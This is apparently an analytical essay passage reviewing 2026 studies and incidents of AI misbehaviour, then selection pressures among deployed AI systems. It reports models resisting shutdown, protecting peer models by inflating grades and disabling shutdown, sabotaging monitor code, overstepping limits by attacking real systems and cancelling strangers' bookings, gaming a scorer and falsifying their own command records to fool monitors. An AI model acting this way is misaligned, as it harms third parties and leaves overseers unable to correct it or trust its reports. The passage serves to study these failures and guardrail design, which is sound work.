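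Critics often object that these scenarios are contrived because the model faces imminent shutdown and has no harmless way to avoid it. In response, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code, where a misaligned model could weaken the tools that oversee it. In one task, the model had to review changes to a monitor that detects scheming in models like itself. No model schemed unprompted. When the researchers added a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, the models sometimes sabotaged the code.

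The hidden-goal condition is some of the better evidence for derived sub-goals. A goal of legal personhood doesn't involve monitors, yet sabotage was most common in tasks involving a monitor of models like the one doing the task. This evidence is imperfect because a model given a secret goal may infer that the researchers want it to play a schemer. Without a hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, under 2 of the 10 prompts that encouraged it to think of itself as an agent. It was also more willing to role-play than the older Gemini 3.0 Pro.

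Developers may struggle to prevent misbehaviour by avoiding the few phrases that cause much of it, because a phrase's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that phrases encouraging Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to think long-term and act as an agent had opposite effects in different prompts. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that a model this sensitive to wording is effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid every phrase that sets it off. That argument is persuasive if the phrases bring out the same aim each time, but less so if they produce unrelated kinds of misbehaviour.

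### Clearer shutdown instructions

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to shutdown more directly. According to Thorstad, they had thirteen models solve a list of maths problems and run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

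Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The runs with clearer instructions are more revealing. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its work left Grok 4 at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

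Ambiguous instructions therefore explain most of the resistance in o3 and GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of models resisting shutdown when their objectives are incomplete. Ambiguity explains less of the resistance in Grok 4, which had already been instructed to stop even in the middle of its work. Grok 4 seems to have treated finishing the problems and allowing shutdown as competing instructions, and usually put the problems first.

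DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the instructions even clearer. They eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep fetching the next task. They also eliminated it by explaining that the developers were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder after learning that.

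In the spreadsheet scenario, a similar threat *increased* sabotage. This may be because the maths models received the news as an explanation of a legitimate request, whereas Gemini came across a recommendation to replace it while working. Whatever the reason, a threat to a model's existence does not reliably make it resist.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but thinks the experiment provides little support for fears of catastrophe, because the task was harmless, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and this was a single study of a single task. These are fair objections to drawing conclusions about catastrophic shutdown resistance, but they are weaker against the wider claim that agents adopt harmful sub-goals, which evidence from very different tasks now supports.

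### Models that protect other models

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models will work against their assigned task to protect another AI system. In one scenario, a model grades 20 answers from another model, which will face shutdown if its score is too low. An honest score would be too low. In another scenario, the model moves files off a server that is about to close. It is told to take only files updated in 2025 or later, and the other model's weights date from 2024, so following the instructions would leave them behind. Nothing in the instructions suggests protecting the other model. The model only has information about how well the two have worked together.

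All eight models in the study protected the other system in some way. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. The language that DeepMind blamed for self-preservation therefore cannot explain this behavior.

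A replication called *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tested five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when it retested the model, possibly because Google had changed it.

The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models distorted their reports about as much for the human as for the AI, which is evidence against any special loyalty between AIs. People often judge colleagues leniently, so the models may have been imitating this. But Potter's team lists safety training as another possible cause, since it could have taught the models too broad an idea of avoiding harm.

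In the replication, researchers tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of post-training to find out when the tendency appears. Its rates for four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 15.1 in the finished model. The mix changed more than the total, with copying weights to another server falling from 9.1% to 2.8% and pretending to comply under observation rising from 0.7% to 5.0%. The tendency was already there after supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers could not check whether it came from pre-training because the base model cannot use tools.

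### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each agent's task was to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to complete as intended. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

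The agents had already found a way to work out the codes without doing the exercises, but they thought the automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any code obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. *AI Safety* points out that the scorer checked only the code, so the agents were trying to evade a check that did not exist. The attack served the task only in that the agents expected it to help them get a passing score.

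Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. They also did not specify which systems it could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal other than the exercise.

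The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it found a real software project with a name similar to its target's. It submitted malicious code to the project to try to get it installed on systems connected to the target, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

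All these agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, so their behaviour may not carry over to ordinary work. A gym booking in Australia is more typical of how people use agents. *AI Safety* recounts an ABC News report about a user who was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user up to third. He immediately asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not.

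In each case, the agent added a harmful step that was not in its instructions but was a plausible route to the assigned result, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. The theory also predicts that a moderate norm against harm would have prevented some of these steps. For example, attacking a stranger's software project adds little to the chance of completing an exercise, so even a fairly weak objection to harming people should have outweighed that small benefit.

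### Replaying the attack

One explanation for the UK case is that Mythos 5 objected to harming people but thought the maintainer was part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, the agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

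With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. As in the shutdown experiment, a clear instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than additional facts did.

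Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

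Anthropic got similar results when it replayed its own Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that it had no authorization, so unclear permission seems to have been a large part of the problem for that model.

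In an Anthropic exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to in roughly 30%.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently, and not necessarily better. DeepMind found that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they suspected a test, but sometimes misbehaved because they concluded that it was a test of deception that they ought to pass. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognized the simulation too often to trust the outcome. In 2025, Apollo had found models acting on a suspicion that they were being tested in fewer than 1% of its runs.

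A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can also make it look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A sceptic could reasonably say that attacking a simulated company hurts nobody.

Mythos 5 made the same statement on the real internet, which weakens this defence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments in the model's answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding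 assistant, although human programmers use such files too.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that the situation isn't real. That seems right for tests that resemble real work. It is less convincing for the blackmail scenario, where the emails include a secret affair and a deadline, much like the setup of a story.

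### Telling the explanations apart

A harmful step may come from reasoning about the task, a habit that earned reward, or a character the model is playing. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain misbehaviour that makes little sense as a way of achieving the user's goal, such as protecting other AIs. An act that does nothing for the task is unlikely to have come from reasoning about it, but an act that helps with the task could still come from habit or from a character.

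Researchers could test for instrumental reasoning by repeating the maths experiment with shutdown after the last problem, as in the parish-register example, so that resisting it would no longer help with the task. Suppose a model resisted in 90% of runs when shutdown would interrupt its work, but in only 20% when it would come afterwards. The unfinished task would then account for 70 percentage points, and the other 20 would need another explanation. A trained habit of finishing things might produce the same difference, so the researchers would also have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. They could test whether the model is playing a character by changing how the prompt describes it without changing what it stands to gain, much as DeepMind did by deleting the phrase about a powerful AI.

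The evidence on protecting other AIs comes closest to meeting this standard. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its *own* shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another AI was present and in 1% when it was alone. The model's need to stay on for its work does not obviously explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other model would "lose its partner", which sounds much more like a character in a story than a calculation about marking answers. Imitation is the most natural explanation, but overly broad safety training is another possibility, and Song says her team does not know the cause.

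The agents in the Hugging Face attack were preoccupied with their scores, which suggests that the attack was a product of reward training. But an agent that simply reasoned from its instructions would also have cared about the scorer, because the instructions stated that it would fail if it used any flaw other than the intended one. The agents that risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others are harder to explain. Some had little to lose because they had already seen their codes and thought the scorer would disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

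Anthropic looked for a source in training and found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning. These did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging biased reasoning. More alignment training reduced it. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and these findings concern the way Mythos 5 explained away the evidence. Reward could still have taught the model to persist at a task regardless of the consequences.

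The gym booking and the attack on the software project are better candidates for instrumental reasoning, because the harmful step depended on details the agent had only just discovered. A fixed habit seems unlikely to include cancelling a particular stranger's reservation. But none of the replays tested whether the agent would still take the harmful step if it were useless for the task. The UK researchers could have told Mythos 5 that compromising the project would not help it reach its target. If the model had attacked anyway, the task would have been a poor explanation for the attack. The gym case is a single anecdote with no comparison.

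Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the alignment training of Mythos 5 may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This could explain why the model's objection to harm didn't prevent the attack, but not why the model considered attacking in the first place. Better training might strengthen the objection enough to prevent such attacks, even if the task still gave the model a reason to consider them.

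A model's written reasoning is also not enough to establish why it acted as it did. Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later withdrew this explanation because it relied on what the models said they believed. Wijk and colleagues had so many transcripts that they relied on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

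### Checking an agent that explains away the evidence

A guardrail must detect that an agent's proposed step is harmful, but it doesn't have to identify why the agent proposed it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

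In principle, a goal-free predictor should be harder to persuade. It would treat the claim "this is a simulation" as something the agent wrote, and use the other evidence to estimate whether the claim was true. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the output more accurately, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from separating the judge from the task. An ordinary model might provide some of the same protection if it saw the evidence without the agent's commentary.

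Neither would help if the records were false. Some of the OpenAI agents developed a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents in the data that Wijk and colleagues examined had used it, apparently only in small tests. A predictor that relied on such records would forecast the consequences of the wrong action. *AI Safety* proposes a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent cannot alter what the monitor stores.

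## Selection among deployed AI systems

People's choices about which AI agents to copy, recommend or stop paying for can make a harmful trait common, even if no developer trained for it and no system is trying to spread it. Guardrails don't influence these choices because they check only what an individual agent proposes to do.

### Variation, inheritance and differing rates of spread

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ, some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the traits that cause those higher rates. These conditions do not require genes, so prompts, model weights and agent software can meet them too.

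Suppose that 1% of the customer service agents in use have a habit of answering every request to cancel a subscription with another question. Companies that use them lose fewer subscribers, so this version spreads 10% faster per round than the ordinary one. After n rounds, the ratio of stalling agents to the rest is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ,

which first exceeds 1 when n is 49. After 100 rounds, about 99% of the agents stall. Nobody has retrained any of them, and none of them wants to spread. If the advantage were only 1%, the stalling agents would need 462 rounds to outnumber the rest. That is a very long time if a round is a yearly contract, but only about 15 months if a round is a day.

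A more general formula, the Price equation, covers any trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives it in roughly this form:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

Here z is a system's trait value, f is the number of copies it leaves, f̄ is the average of f across systems, and z′ is the average trait value among a system's copies. The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the average change during copying, with more weight given to systems that leave more copies. For the customer service agents, z is 1 if an agent stalls and 0 if it doesn't. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero, and selection raises the share of stalling agents from 1% to about 1.1% in the first round.

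Gradient training, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the weights inside one network. Selection changes how many networks of each kind there are, without changing any of them. It can favor a trait that nobody has measured, as long as networks with that trait tend to be copied more.

### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks that this process could end with humanity losing control of its future. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes an argument with four main premises:

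1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition will be strong enough for selection to overcome developers' safety efforts.
3. Selection usually produces selfish behaviour.
4. Selfish systems that are more intelligent than people could take control away from them.

The first premise is easy to accept. Companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, so there will be many systems. Developers reuse earlier designs and data, and they imitate rivals that do well. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. People abandoned Internet Explorer as it fell behind, and Microsoft built its successor on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

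Hendrycks expects companies to keep giving up oversight of their AI systems, since a firm that checks its AI's every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. He supports this with the history of the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later deep-learning systems are more capable but much harder to understand, and developers accepted that trade. This history is good evidence that developers will sacrifice transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition will defeat safety measures in general, because a company can also lose customers by selling a dangerous product.

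In the third premise, Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions that kill another male's cubs, for example, leave more cubs of their own, although they don't understand inheritance. Similarly, people are less likely to switch off an AI that is hard to remove from a company's operations, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove. An AI that only appears useful may also spread as widely as one that is useful.

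Hendrycks also argues that agents with weak constraints will beat agents with strong ones. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus some illegal ones. But whether those extra options are profitable depends on the penalties. Suppose breaking the law earns a company an extra $20,000 a month, and the authorities catch it in one month out of ten. A $100,000 fine costs it an average of $10,000 a month, so rivals will want to copy the unscrupulous agent. A $300,000 fine costs an average of $30,000 a month, which is more than the company gains, so rivals will want the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks suggests regulation as one way to change what selection favours.

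The fourth premise requires a stronger kind of selfishness than the third provides. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't intend to. Selection could easily produce a lot of this kind of selfishness without producing a system that plots against its operators.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in the journal *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract describes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. It also describes an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception,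 even among very simple systems.

Much of the evidence described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* comes from digital evolution. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them. In the later system Avida, programs had protected memory and earned rewards for logic tasks, and conflict between hosts and parasites led to more complex programs.

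Tierra is especially relevant to the two-route argument because neither reward training nor imitation can explain its parasites. Its programs never learned from human text, and nobody rewarded them for stealing. The parasites harmed only other programs in a sandbox.

Even someone who chooses which organisms survive can lose control of what evolves. The computer scientist Charles Ofria once tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that copied themselves slowly during the test and faster afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognize, some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could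 still copy itself faster later. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

None of those organisms understood that it was being tested. They deceived Ofria only in the sense that the ones he failed to catch multiplied. Müller and colleagues draw the same lesson from antibiotics. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their paper, states that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes that control.

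They also think AI will be harder to breed safely than livestock. Breeding a cow for milk doesn't make it better at escaping, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it evade their control. Their warning is about the near future, as they accept that today's self-improving systems remain in sandboxes. They also accept that the breeder scenario is less likely than the ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe.

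### Dogs and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. People often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became docile as a result. Selfishness is typical of *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

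So far, people decide which AI systems to build and release, and they mostly want obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich add that AI evolves less gradually than animals do, since engineers redesign whole systems and borrow ideas from competitors. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select AI for its ability to kill, just as some breeders selected dogs for viciousness. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

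Müller and colleagues object that this assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model or an agent's settings files, so users, hobbyists and competitors all take part in selection. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that countless farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without central control, and that their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. A platform that selects AI for its ability to hold people's attention may do harm, as tobacco companies do, but Boudry attributes that harm to the pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution. He adds that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control.

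In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that a breeder can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, and so will probably miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, though it would make an ecosystem possible.

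Boudry and Friederich make the stronger argument about selfishness, because people can breed it out as well as in. But breeders also get traits they never wanted. People who liked flat-faced dogs ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people change a breed just by favouring certain animals, and AI users may be doing the same. Someone who keeps using the assistant she enjoys most may be helping to select for assistants that make users dependent, even though she isn't choosing dependence and may not think of herself as selecting anything.

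### A market for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced an unwanted trait of this kind. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

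In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (piece of text) they wrote. They wrote about 309 tokens each in the first round, so a typical agent was losing 209 units a round and would be bankrupt by the fifth. By the end, average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply to 10%.

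The second market did not directly reward or penalize accuracy. But the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy covaried negatively with the number of copies an agent left. Some of the surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

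The rewriting step could have caused the change by itself, for example if Claude tended to shorten prompts. To test this, the researchers ran a third version without payments, replacing two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the rewriting was biased, it seems to have favoured careful work, and the market pressure for cheap answers outweighed that bias.

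The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming, and an auditor who searched their reasoning for a plan to cheat customers would have found none. The experiment met all three of Lewontin's conditions by design. It used only one model, and a market that pays in full for wrong answers is artificial. Most customers would notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice that a cheap legal or medical assistant was wrong slightly more often than an expensive one.

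Selection does not always make agents behave worse. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving, and the more successful half of each generation passed on advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment had no comparison without selection, so some of the change might be due to the way agents wrote new strategies.

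### Agents that must earn money to survive

Spore.fun was an attempt to run this kind of process in a real market. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network launched it in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for several months in *Spore in the Wild*. Like the Automaton, each agent had to pay for its own computing, which it did by issuing a cryptocurrency token and promoting it on social media. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the agent did not reproduce within a set period, such as 14 days, it had to destroy itself.

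An agent's offspring inherited its settings with random changes, for instance to how often they posted. The rules therefore allowed for variation, inheritance and differing rates of reproduction. The second generation had two agents, the third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 2025, only the original agent was still alive, and its token was worth about $1.1 million in total.

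The population is too small to tell whether any inherited trait helped. Much of an agent's success depended on how excited traders were that week. Boudry and Friederich count such dependence on luck as a reason to call a case of evolution marginal, since selection can accumulate useful traits only if success depends on those traits.

Traders and automated bots known as snipers also preyed on the agents. They watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new token as soon as it appeared, which ruined the launch for everyone else. A hastily written patch spread the money over seven possible launches, and a later version abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong call this an arms race. It does resemble one, although the defences came from rewritten software rather than from random changes that happened to survive.

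People also took part in the breeding. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), the owners of a parent's tokens voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. Spore.fun was therefore partly a breeder scenario, even though its founding rule was that only AI may create AI. Spore.fun is good evidence that people will build such systems, but not that the agents evolved a dangerous goal.

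### Models and personas that users keep

Ordinary users also help decide which models survive. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected, many of whom missed its warm manner. In Lewontin's terms, the models varied and their traits affected how long they stayed in use. Inheritance is less certain, because a successor resembles the older model only if its developer wants it to. Developers can also select against a trait. Boudry notes that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models, which he considers an example of domestication.

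Personas can spread more directly. In 2025 Adele Lopez described on the forum LessWrong how some ChatGPT users had formed close relationships with mystical personas that often talked about spirals. Some of these users posted prompts online meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Such prompts vary, and anyone who copies one passes on its contents. Some plausibly spread faster than others because of what they contain, but a collection of online posts can't show how much faster, or whether the persona itself was the reason.

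Selection could spread behavior that a model learned by imitation. A model trained on many stories about AI might occasionally play a character that asks its user to help it survive. If users who hear that request are more likely to post the prompt that produced it, such characters will become more common than those that never ask. Removing the stories or the reposting might each prevent this, so the case doesn't show that selection is a route separate from imitation.

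### Competition between tools and agents

A developer could avoid some of these dangers by selling AI that only answers questions. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that agents would outcompete such tools. An agent can act without waiting for a person to read its advice and carry it out. It may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

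The economic half of that prediction has held up well. Language models began as text predictors, and companies and hobbyists now run them as agents. The products varied in how much they could do on their own, customers preferred some to others, and developers copied what sold, so all three conditions were present. But developers also foresaw the demand and set out to build agents, so selection was only part of the cause.

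An agent's advantage over a tool depends on how serious its mistakes are. Suppose that each can solve a problem in one minute, but a person needs another ten minutes to check the tool's answer and act on it. The agent saves ten minutes per job. If it makes a serious mistake in 5% of jobs that the person would have caught, the tool is the better choice only when repairing a mistake takes more than 200 minutes. This might keep customers using tools in surgery or aviation, but it won't where someone other than the customer bears the harm, as when an agent sends a thousand strangers misleading emails.

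### Reward without anyone to set it

Selection can look like reward maximization for a whole population. If x is a variant's share of the population and f is its rate of copying, its share in the next round is

x′ = x × f / f̄.

If a developer chooses f to reflect what she wants, selection is just another way of training by reward, and it can go wrong in the same ways. *The artificial life lesson* describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. When researchers asked it to fix a sorting program, their tests checked only whether anything in the output was out of order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another case, it deleted the file that held the correct answers. Both are examples of goal misspecification and don't need a separate route to explain them.

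The formula itself is harmless. It also describes how the Predictor's ideal target, the Bayesian posterior, updates its hypotheses. After each new record, a hypothesis's weight is multiplied by how well it predicted that record, then divided by how well all the hypotheses predicted it on average. Success for a hypothesis means fitting the records, but for a customer service agent it can mean keeping people from cancelling.

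When nobody sets the reward, there is no written objective to correct. To get rid of the stalling agents, someone would have to change what hundreds of companies gain from using them. The standard of success can also change as the population does. For example, a parasite in Tierra does well only while it has hosts to exploit. And because no system needs to know the standard, the argument that a trained system might seize control of its own reward doesn't apply.

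Markets fall between GenProg and Tierra. Each customer has reasons for choosing a product, but nobody chooses the overall result. If a single company deliberately keeps the agents that hold people's attention longest, reward maximization is a fair description, although people are doing the maximizing. If the trait spreads because thousands of people stop using less absorbing assistants, calling this "reward" makes the word cover any process with winners and losers. Tierra's parasites pass the removal test most clearly. Selection can therefore be a separate route to harmful behaviour, although nobody has yet shown it producing a dangerous goal in deployed AI systems.

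### Predictors that need customers

The Scientist AI would be at a disadvantage in this competition. To get a job done, a customer would have to run the Predictor in a scaffold, wait for the guardrail to check each step and accept some needless refusals. If that made the system spread 10% more slowly than an unguarded rival, it could start with 99% of the market and be in the minority after about 50 rounds.

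The Predictor's developers could avoid much of this by selling it as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Demand for it would then grow with the number of agents. But many of the companies running those agents would prefer a guardrail that rarely interrupts them. A guardrail that missed some harms could outsell a better one, especially if the harms fell on people other than its buyers.

Consequence-invariant training does not protect against selection among deployed systems, because its rule binds only the developer. Once several predictors are for sale, customers can favour one because of the effects of its outputs.

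Suppose estate agents choose which predictor estimates the flood risk of the houses they advertise. The predictors are about equally accurate overall, but one has too few records from one stretch of coast and understates the risk there. Houses there sell faster with that predictor's estimates, so estate agents on the coast recommend it to one another. Its errors thus lead agents to choose it, even though its developer followed every rule and the predictor has no preference about house sales.

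How much this matters depends on how rare such errors are. If one training run in 1,000 produced this fault, a single developer would have a 0.1% chance of selling a faulty predictor. If 1,000 developers each trained one independently, the chance of at least one faulty predictor would be 63%, and the market could then spread it. But if the chance per run were one in 10²⁰, even a million predictors would almost certainly include no faulty ones for the market to spread. A very strong version of Bengio and colleagues' bound would therefore protect against market selection too. However, their bound concerns serious harm, and milder faults such as this one could be far more common.

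Developers might copy the data sources and settings of whichever predictor sold best, which would make the problem worse. If each generation's bestseller put the odds of a flood 10% lower than the last, then after 20 generations a real risk of 20% would be predicted as about 3%. Training on good flood records would correct this, so the danger is greatest where records are scarce.

In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If deceiving these people adds to a system's success, as real ability does, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, a system that scores 9 for usefulness and 3 for deception would beat an honest one that scores 10 and 0. Developers would therefore be mistaken to assume that customers always know best. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance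 on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement.

Buyers could judge predictors by tests against records that no forecasts had influenced. Such tests would catch the coastal error only if they included enough houses on that coast. Regulators could also track which systems descend from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a deployed AI system can create new copies, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, how they can change, what pressures select among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. A single public predictor with fixed weights would leave little for selection to act on, but everyone would be exposed to the same blind spots.

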